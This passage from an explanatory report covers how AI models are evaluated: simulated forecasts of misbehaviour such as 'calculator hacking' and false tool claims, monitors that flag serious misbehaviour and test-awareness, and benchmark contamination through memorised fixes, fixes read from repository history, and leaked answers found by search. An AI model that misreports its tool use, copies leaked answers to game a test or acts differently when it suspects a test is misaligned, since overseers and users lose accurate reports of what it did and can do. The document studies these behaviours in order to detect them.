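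A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the model's real working conditions. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed conversations with GPT-5.4 using GPT-5.4 itself. The model and conversations matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5.

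The researchers suspect that the main fault was in the engineering. They generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves real users, and have since corrected this. They do not explain how this difference suppressed calculator hacking in particular. The behaviour depends on a browser tool that accepts sums and a model inclined to use it that way, so a small change in how the software presents the tool could plausibly remove the behaviour. But the forecast for false tool results, which also depend on tools, was almost exact. This is only weak evidence that the simulated tools were realistic, because errors from the environment and from the choice of conversations can cancel out.

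Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2 requires no simulation and would have predicted calculator hacking better, with an error of 3.2. The same assumption also gives an error of 3.2 for false tool results, where the simulation did far better. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat this assumption on the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). But the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about before a release.

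The researchers also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model was already in use, because they had improved the simulation. They finalized the new forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the real rates, so the results are a fair test of whether the method can predict unseen rates. However, OpenAI did not have these exact numbers when it decided to release the model.

Tools remain the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A web page may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model edit real files could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, the researchers had a second language model write the tool results. They gave it the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge then tried to pick the real continuation from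 a pair, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model worked without these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In such a simulated trajectory, a model wrote the observations too. If the agent accurately reports a simulated test result, its report is honest even though no test ran. The grader therefore has to compare the reply with the observations the agent received.

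### Later models

In June 2026, the GPT-5.6 system card reported a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in which OpenAI saw no calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 had also been close to zero. The simulation had changed considerably by then, so OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against that model's real rates. When OpenAI used the updated simulation to reproduce GPT-5.5's behaviour on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. The forecast for Sol also predicted 10% fewer replies in which the model concealed its uncertainty.

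OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulations of the company's internal coding work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol on 54,218 matched tasks. Serious misbehaviour means actions such as deleting data without approval, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the models made false claims about searches. Less serious flags, which include many kinds of deception, fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

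Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Replaying real work may therefore be losing some of its advantage over ordinary tests, at least for coding agents. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

### Grading without the reasoning trace

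OpenAI's graders could read the model's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot normally obtain. To find out how much this mattered, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They graded the replies once with the reasoning trace and once without it, then compared both sets of estimated rates of misaligned behaviour with the rates in real use. The mean error across categories was 2.5 with the trace and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

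Sheahan and Carroll ran the same comparison with o3 and GPT-5 included, and the errors were 3.6 and 4.0. Their graders could still see every tool call when the reasoning was hidden. Most of the evidence of calculator hacking therefore remained visible, since the sum is in the call's argument and the model's pretence is in its reply.

Other categories depend more on the trace. Without it, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one would expect, since a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. Stating something as fact against the model's own reasoning cannot be defined without the trace, so a grader who lacks it can only guess from signs in the reply.

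The comparison has fewer than ten categories, so it could easily miss a real difference. It also tests only whether the graders arrive at the right overall rate, and two graders can both flag 35 replies in 100,000 but disagree about which 35. The rate may be enough for a regulator comparing two models, but a user who wants to know whether one particular answer came from a search needs the grader to be right about that answer. The real-use rates that serve as the standard of comparison were also measured by graders that had read the reasoning, which probably favours graders with the trace a little.

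Access to the reasoning makes a larger difference on OpenAI's tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. In the GPT-5.4 system card, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Those tests include sabotage and other tasks in which the actions can look harmless, whereas a false claim about a tool usually leaves a mismatch between the log and the reply.

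### Auditing from outside

An outside auditor has no access to OpenAI's private conversations or reasoning traces. WildChat can partly substitute for the conversations. Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44 across all tracked categories, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When predicting which of two models would misbehave less, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, better than the 50% expected from guessing but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

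The forecasts were worst for the tool-related behaviour that matters most here. Sheahan and Carroll picked out the six categories most closely linked to agents and tools, including calculator hacking and false tool results, and reported errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with a mean error of 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviour as a whole, unless they averaged the two in different ways. Larger errors for these categories are still plausible, because the WildChat conversations they used give a model few occasions to use a tool and misreport it. About two thirds of the conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which appeared in WildChat at about the right rate, seems to have been a lucky exception.

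To catch false claims about tools, an auditor gains more from seeing complete tool calls, with arguments and results, than from reading the reasoning. An auditor who saw only a count of calls, or only a note that the model used the web, would have missed calculator hacking. The auditor also needs the same tools that ordinary users' conversations run on. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, yet its estimate was off by a factor of 21 when its simulation differed from the real product. An outsider who connects a substitute browser to the model could be off by more.

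The sample also has to be large. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, 100,000 replayed conversations would contain about 35 cases of calculator hacking. A sample of 10,000 would contain three or four, too few to tell whether the rate had doubled since the last release.

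## SWE-bench Verified: software fixes remembered from training

Recall from training is harder to detect than a false claim about a search because it leaves no mismatch between the reply and the tool-call log. The problem is common in programming benchmarks because many of them use old bugs whose fixes anyone can read online.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from the original SWE-bench of 2023, which took bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They cover 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. An agent receives the text of a report and a copy of the project from before the fix, and has to change the code. The graders then run tests that the agent never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass on the new, and others check that the change broke nothing else. Each task also has a reference solution,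 called the gold patch, which lists the lines that the project's own programmers added and removed to fix the problem.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks and discarded 68.3% of them, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests. At the time, the best GPT-4o result on the new set was 33.2%. OpenAI also warned that training data taken from the internet probably already included the tasks.

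### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

Part of the reason was that many tests were still unfair. OpenAI asked at least six experienced engineers to review each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct fix that gives the function any other name fails before the tests check what the code does.

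Such faults make a task useless for measuring skill, but they can help an investigator detect recall. A model that supplies an unstated name has guessed it correctly, followed a naming convention, or learned the name somewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which was one of the first signs of contamination the company noticed in its own models.

### The `edit_only` line

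On one of these tasks, number 14725 in the Django set, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning trace: "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." It then reasoned that its copy of Django was a 2022 development version of 4.1, so the code might predate the parameter, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1.

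The name could not have come from the hidden tests, and the old code did not yet contain the parameter. A programmer who understood the request might have guessed the same words, but a guess does not explain the release number. GPT-5.2 treated the parameter as something that already existed, placed it within two releases, and compared that date with the version it was working on, which someone inventing a name would have no reason to do.

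The weight of such a detail depends on how likely it would be without earlier exposure:

```
weight = P(detail appears | model saw it in training)
         ───────────────────────────────────────────
         P(detail appears | model did not see it)
```

If one in ten capable programmers would have picked the name `edit_only` unprompted, the name alone multiplies the odds of exposure by at most ten. The release number is much harder to guess, so it is far stronger evidence of exposure.

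GPT-5.2 could also have read the name during the task, for example in a newer copy of Django or in a record of later changes left on the machine. The tool-call log would show whether it did, but OpenAI published the line of reasoning without the commands around it. The wording "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" fits an uncertain memory better than something the model had just read.

Even so, the line shows only that GPT-5.2 knew something about Django's later history. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, which any Django programmer might read, so the model could have learned it without seeing the benchmark or the gold patch. Such knowledge would count as expertise in a real job, but it spoils the test because the model is supposed to work as if nobody had designed the fix yet.

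### Fifteen turns to draw out a memory

A model rarely writes down where its knowledge came from, so OpenAI built an automated probe to look for memorised details directly. In the probe, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified.

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. It had 15 turns to draw task-specific details out of the target. It could change the target's standing instructions and the question. It could also write the first words of the target's reply, which the target then continued.
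3. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new information about the task had appeared, and graded the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier turns to choose its next approach.
4. Where the grade was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI went on to publish.

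The fourth step matters because the questioner had the answer. Over 15 turns, it could easily have included part of the patch in a hint and then had that part repeated back to it.

The most convincing published case comes from Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 gave it only the identifier `django__django-11099` and asked for the task's text and patch. Gemini replied that Django's username validators accept a name ending in a line break, named the right file, and wrote this change for each of two classes:

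```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break, whereas `\Z` matches only at the very end. A competent programmer who knew about the bug could have written the same fix, but the question mentioned neither usernames nor line breaks. Gemini also gave the correct positions of both changes in the file, which nobody could work out from an identifier.

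The other two published cases are weaker than OpenAI describes. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing, which nearly states the fix. It answered with a check for a missing username or password, so only the password check goes beyond the hint. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check at the top of the function, before the code that looks for the username under another label, such as an email address, while the gold patch puts it after that code. At the top, the check would reject valid logins on sites that use such a label.

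Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the old public code, and an agent working on the task could have read them by opening the file. The quotation shows that Opus had memorised some of Astropy, but Opus had learned from the question that the fix stopped what those lines did.

OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks received each grade. It also deliberately excluded reasoning models from the three targets and acknowledged that the targets probably differed in ability, so the results cannot be used to rank the companies. A failed probe is weak evidence that a model had not memorized a fix, because the probe might have succeeded with more than 15 questions.

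A later study, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does give rates. Human experts revealed each problem statement to a model piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied correct details that they had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed some evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That figure includes cases in which the model only named an affected file or function, which a person who knows the project can often do. The better measure of exposure is how often the model produced actual content from the patch or the tests, which happened on more than 18% of tasks.

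### Naming the faulty file

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam had raised the same suspicion with a simpler test in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file contained the bug. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch.

Some issues mention the path or contain an import statement that reveals it, so Liang and colleagues also reported results without those issues. The table gives the ten models' average score and, in brackets, the score of o3, which did best on SWE-bench Verified.

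| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% (76%) | 59% (70%) |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 64% (69%) | 57% (63%) |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 50% (59%) | 39% (50%) |
| Seven other popular projects | 50% (55%) | 37% (47%) |

The other projects include NumPy and PyTorch, which are widely used and very probably in the training data. Models named the right file in half of those issues, so a correct answer often reflects only familiarity with how a project organises its code. Models scored 17 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, and that difference still needs explaining.

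Liang and colleagues propose two causes: memory of particular tasks, and a bias towards the 12 projects as a whole. The averages support the first much better. The models do no better on newer issues from the 12 projects than on issues from elsewhere, so their advantage is limited to the older issues. Clearer descriptions can't account for much of that advantage, because the models score nearly as high on the tasks that missed the human screening.

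The age of the issues is harder to rule out as an innocent explanation. Programmers add and move files, so a model trained before such a change will name the wrong path whether or not it memorised any answers. Some of the drop on newer issues may therefore come from outdated knowledge of the projects.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the models' versions also occurred in the real fix (tokens are small pieces of text). For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues. They also gave models the lines just before a change and asked them to continue. Depending on the model, the output reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks. They ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified,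 so there is no comparison to show how often a model would produce a short change by chance.

All ten models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current systems.

### From exposure to cause

A model that can recite a patch has seen it, but it may still have solved the task without using that memory. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes an attempt in which Mythos worked out a solution, built it and tested it, and only at the end seemed to recall the gold patch. The code it submitted contained the same helper functions as the gold patch. The trajectory shows that Mythos already had its own solution by then, but someone who compared only the two patches would conclude that it had remembered the fix.

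Anthropic estimated how much memorisation affected the overall score. A Claude model compared every submitted patch with the gold patch and gave a probability that the solver had memorised it. The model treated distinctive comments and identical code as evidence where other solutions were possible, and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged long stretches of matching comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any attempt by any model looked suspicious, and recalculated the scores.

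At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points on any version. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and cited similar gains on private tests that are not in any training data.

The private tests are the stronger part of that argument, because the auditor looks for copied text and a model can use a memory without copying anything. It may remember which file to open, or that the developers chose to raise a warning instead of an error, and then write the code in its own way. Anthropic noticed that Mythos kept roughly the same pass rate when the flagged tasks were added back, while the older models' rates fell. It accepts that Mythos may have memorised some of the harder tasks.

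Mythos scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If nobody could pass the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so Mythos must have passed at least 51 of them in an average run. Perhaps the engineers were too pessimistic, and a strong model can guess many unstated requirements from a project's conventions. But remembering the fixes from training would produce the same result, and the score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

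Chen and colleagues came closer to testing cause, using a variant of the substitution test. They left each bug in place and disguised the project around it. Software between the agent and the code changed the project's names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and translated the agent's commands back to the original names. They also reworded the bug report, reordered the definitions in the relevant files and rewrote nearby code without changing what it did. A model that depends on having seen the project before should do worse on the disguised version.

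| Model | Tasks solved, original | Tasks solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why Gemini's score fell the most. For the three other models, changing the names caused most of the drop. Rewording the bug report did not change the scores of the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's by two points.

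This pattern suggests familiarity with the projects more than memory of particular fixes. On one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. It searched at once for the right Django term in the original, but had to explore the folders first in the disguised version, as a programmer who had used Django for years would also have to do. In the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, this kind of exploration accounted for over 80% of the additional actions.

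The disguise may also make the tasks harder for everyone, since the name `QuerySet` gives a newcomer a better idea of its purpose than `LedgerSuite` does. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that people had created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. With so few solved, chance could hide a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified, which would have left about 14 or 15.

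None of these methods can show that a model produced a particular solution without relying on memory. The `edit_only` case is unusual because GPT-5.2 wrote down what it remembered. It could have added the parameter without mentioning this, and its reasoning would then have looked like ordinary design work. A remark like the one about Django 4.1 is therefore good evidence of recall, but a trace without such a remark is very weak evidence that the model worked independently.

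### Fixes found in the repository's history

An agent can also find a known fix without remembering it. A project's repository stores every past version of its files alongside the current ones. To set up a task, the benchmark's builders return the files to their state before the fix. If they copy the whole repository, the later versions remain on the machine, and the agent can read the fix there.

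Kirgis and colleagues list this among the shortcuts people have found by reading logs. The evidence for it is much stronger than for recall, because the log contains the command that opened the later version, the text it returned, and soon afterwards a patch that matches that text, so an investigator does not have to judge how likely a correct guess would have been.

The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later versions of the code from its test environments, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-software company Cursor. Jain had a model audit 731 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The auditing model classed 9% as taking the fix from the repository's history, and many more as finding it on the public web. With the history removed and the internet almost entirely blocked,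 the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Part of that fall may come from losing ordinary documentation, which a programmer would be free to consult.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions. Yet ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve found Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 reading fixes from the history in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. The two studies used different set-ups, and Jain notes that the wording of the instructions changes how often agents look up fixes. Opus 4.6 may also have copied fixes it could have written itself. A reader can confirm from a log that the agent looked the answer up, but needs a run without access to the history to tell whether the agent could have solved the problem without it.

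Blocking access only prevents a model from looking up fixes, so the 73.0% that Opus 4.8 scored in the closed environment may still include fixes it remembered from training.

### SWE-bench Pro and its successors

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's probe had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. This comparison makes SWE-bench Pro look somewhat cleaner than it is, because its patches are longer and spread over several files, so a model could remember much of a patch and still fail to reproduce all of it. Anthropic's auditor also found signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro.

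OpenAI withdrew the recommendation later the same year for a different reason. It estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken.

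Like the `get_annotation` task, many of these tasks have tests that require something the description leaves out. These tests favor a model that remembers the original fix or an agent that finds it. Other tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. Unless someone first separates the two kinds, a high score on the faulty tasks is much weaker evidence of recall than GPT-5.2's success on the 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

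OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specially for testing. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), published in November, is one such benchmark, with 100 tasks in 87 open-source projects. Practising engineers wrote the requests, and the reference solutions remain unpublished, so there should be no public fix for a model to have memorised or for an agent to find in the project's history. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit. Pigott released 24 of the tasks with their graders and kept the other 76 private, since anything public can end up in later models' training data.

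## Perplexity and Tongyi research agents: test answers found by searching

In search-time contamination, an agent finds leaked test answers through a real search. It can truthfully say that it looked the answer up, so comparing its claims with the log does not reveal the contamination. An investigator has to examine the pages the search returned.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this happened to three research agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with the Center for AI Safety. The researchers tested the agents on HLE's 2,500 questions, on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, and on GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions were meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. They ran GPQA four times to reduce the effect of chance.

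### Copies on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where researchers share models and datasets. HLE and GPQA are gated there, meaning users need permission to open them. But anyone with permission can upload an ungated copy, and some people had done so.

Han and colleagues logged every address that the agents retrieved and searched it for telltale pieces of text. For HLE, the rule amounts to this:

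```
flag the question if any retrieved address contains both "huggingface" and "hle"
```

The table gives the share of questions with at least one flagged address. For GPQA, it counts each of the four attempts separately.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

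On HLE, these rates amount to 80 to 86 questions per agent. Anyone with the log can repeat the check in seconds, but the rule would miss a copy called "humanitys-last-exam", a copy on a mirror site with a different address, and any blog post that discusses a question. It would also flag a dataset about athletes, because "athlete" contains "hle". A dataset page may display only some of its rows, so a flagged address doesn't prove that the agent saw the question it was working on.

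The rates also depend on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that several of the search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The figures therefore describe Perplexity's agents in May and June 2025 and are weak evidence of how often other agents find test answers elsewhere.

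### An agent that discards its own answer

In one published trace, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer to an HLE question and then found the official answer in an ungated copy of the test. It compared the two and submitted the official one.

This trace is much better evidence of copying than a flagged address, because it shows the agent giving one answer before it used the key and a different one afterward. An investigator does not need to trust the agent's explanation for the switch. A trace would not show whether the key mattered if the agent's own answer already matched the key, or if the agent wrote nothing down before opening the page. Han and colleagues found several traces in which an agent acknowledged the leaked answer, but they give only examples and no count.

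On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every flagged question correctly, about 7 points above their usual score, but the difference was not statistically significant. On GPQA, the agents did no better on flagged questions, and sometimes did slightly worse.

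To check whether the flagged questions were simply easier, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Difficulty cannot explain the fall, because the questions were the same in both runs. The rerun is a form of substitution test in which the agent receives whatever the search engine returns in place of the blocked pages. Those results may include a copy of the answer on another site, in which case the fall understates the total effect of leaked answers.

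Blocking also revealed an effect on GPQA for Sonar Deep Research, which the comparison between flagged and unflagged questions had hidden.

The effect on the overall score is small. A fall of 15 percentage points on Sonar Pro's 84 flagged HLE questions would mean about 13 fewer correct answers, or half a point on the whole test. Han and colleagues point out that small errors can matter in a close ranking, since o3 leads o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, by only 2.2 points on HLE. Half a point would not reverse that order, but their argument depends more on whether people can trust the results than on the number of points.

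### Five search conditions

Answers might also appear on sites other than Hugging Face. Perplexity lets developers allow or exclude specific websites and filter pages by date. Han and colleagues used these settings to run each test under five conditions.

| Condition | What the agent could search | What the condition helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | The score that a developer would normally report |
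| No search | Nothing | What the model can do alone |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | The contribution of copies on that site |
| Hugging Face only | Nothing except Hugging Face | The most that the site could contribute by itself |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the test's release | The contribution of pages published later, including all copies of the test |

Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on HLE with the default search as without search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of this gain, as expected, since the site appears in the results for so few questions.

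The rest of the gain could come from honest research or from copies on other sites. Scale AI says that people checked HLE's potentially searchable questions by hand, with help from Perplexity's Sonar models and others, and removed those that a web search easily solved. The remaining questions may still be answerable through several searches in a row, so a large gain from searching is not in itself a sign of copying.

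The date cutoff addresses this more directly. A page published before the test's release can't be a copy of the test, although it can be the article that a question's author worked from. With the cutoff, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were well above those without search but consistently below those with the default search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Pages published after the release therefore seem to have helped. Some may have contained leaked answers, and others may have been new papers that any researcher would be entitled to read.

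GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition. The models could already answer most of the questions alone, and a leaked answer changes the score only on a question that the model would otherwise get wrong. Leaks were also rare, with flagged addresses in 4.15% of Sonar Deep Research's attempts. Even if blocking Hugging Face had lowered its score on those attempts by 15 points, its total would have dropped by only about 0.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. The models could therefore have copied answers to individual questions even though their total scores stayed stable.

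### Date filters that let later pages through

The date condition depends on Perplexity's filter, which relies on the date recorded for each page and may let through pages that have no recorded date.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. For each of 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, they searched for pages from before the day the question opened. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the outcome, from 0 to 4.

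On Google, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and a page directly revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These figures are approximate, because the rating model matched human labels exactly on 76.1% of a sample of 134 pages, with most disagreements between neighbouring grades. The filters failed too often for such errors to be the explanation.

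One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021. The search returned an article from 2016, but the website had since added a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. In other cases, a site had updated an old page or displayed the wrong date for its last update. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without mentioning a war, a reader can infer that none broke out by 2024.

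El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped a forecaster. They gave 93 yes-or-no questions to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with different sets of pages, and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A lower score is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major or direct leaks. Clean pages barely helped on these questions, so a developer who relied on the date filter could have mistaken the effect of the leaks for skill at research. The sample exaggerates how much leaks would inflate an average score, because it includes only questions for which the search had returned at least one direct answer.

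Unlike in search-time contamination, the pages in these leaks report the event and were not derived from the test. But the leaks weaken the date condition in Han and colleagues' study. If a filter admits later pages, the score with the cutoff is too high, and the contribution of later pages looks too small. A filter can also wrongly exclude old pages, which has the opposite effect. Leaks were probably a smaller problem for HLE than for the forecasting questions, since Han and colleagues ran their searches within months of HLE's release. In the forecasting study, about 46% of pages contained later information for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, compared with about 27% for cutoffs in 2025, because websites had had less time to change them.

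### Three levels of leakage

In their contamination study, Wang and colleagues gave the Tongyi agent six sets of medical questions to try to find out what it had actually read. Medical exam questions suit this purpose because exam-preparation sites, flashcard collections and forums reproduce them widely.

Their scheme has three levels:

- Metadata leakage occurs when the search results include an address that points towards test material, such as a dataset's name or a site for exam questions. The agent need not open the page.
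- Question-context leakage occurs when the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or very specific context such as the article it came from, but not the official answer.
- Explicit answer leakage occurs when the retrieved text contains both the question and its official answer.

The second level is broader than Han and colleagues' definition of search-time contamination, which requires that the material come from the test. An article that a question's author used existed before the test, and finding it may be what a good researcher should do. Whether finding it counts as cheating depends on whether the test is supposed to measure reasoning without the source.

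A question can reach more than one level. The table, calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts, shows how many questions had at least one suspicious address and how many had an explicit answer leak.

| Test | Questions | Suspicious address | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% |
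| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance examinations, stands out because the agent found the answer key for nearly a quarter of its questions. The two newest sets, MedXpertQA and the HLE questions, had the fewest explicit leaks, probably because other websites have had less time to copy them.

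The wide gap between the two columns is partly due to how the address detector works. Wang and colleagues search each address for two groups of patterns. The first covers sites that often host test material, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the flashcard site Quizlet, along with general words such as "quiz", "question" and "test". The second contains patterns tied to one test, such as "medqa". In medicine, the general words can match unrelated pages, such as one about liver function tests or, unless the pattern requires a whole word, one about the intestine. Many of the flagged addresses may therefore have led to ordinary medical information.

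### Matching text and judging answers

For the second level, the detector compares the question with the retrieved text. It finds the longest unbroken run of characters that occurs in both and divides its length by the length of the question:

```
overlap = length of longest common substring / length of question
```

For example, the invented question "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" has 39 characters, including spaces and the question mark. If capitalization is ignored, three possible pages would score as follows.

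| Text on the page | Longest shared run | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy? Vitamin C." | The whole question, 39 characters | 1.00 |
| "Scurvy is a disease caused by vitamin C deficiency." | " deficiency", 11 characters | 0.28 |
| "Lack of which vitamin leads to scurvy? Vitamin C." | "which vitamin ", 14 characters | 0.36 |

The method separates the copied question from the encyclopedia sentence, although both contain the answer. But the third page is also a quiz question with its answer, and rewording has lowered its score almost to the encyclopedia sentence's score. The method also can't detect whether the answer is present, so the first page would still score 1.00 if someone deleted "Vitamin C". Real medical questions often describe a patient in several sentences, so a long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

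To find explicit answers, Wang and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro compare the retrieved text with the question and its official answer. The model had to find both a long passage copied from the question and the correct answer attached to it. Its instructions excluded a similar question about a patient of a different age, a copied question without an answer, and general medical knowledge from which a reader could deduce the answer. The model would therefore have to classify the reworded scurvy question as clean.

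Human reviewers checked the judge on two of the tests. For the first 160 Medbullets questions, they labelled the cases themselves. All the cases the judge flagged were real leaks (100% precision), and it flagged 83.3% of the real leaks (recall). On MedQA, they reviewed only the cases the judge had flagged, and 94.85% of those were real leaks. Recall on MedQA is unknown because nobody checked the unflagged cases.

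The recall figure rests on little evidence. The judge flagged only ten steps in the whole Medbullets set, so the part that people labelled can have contained at most a dozen real leaks. One more missed case would have changed the figure noticeably. The high precision is more useful in practice because an investigator can usually believe a flagged case.

### Why questions with leaks can have lower scores

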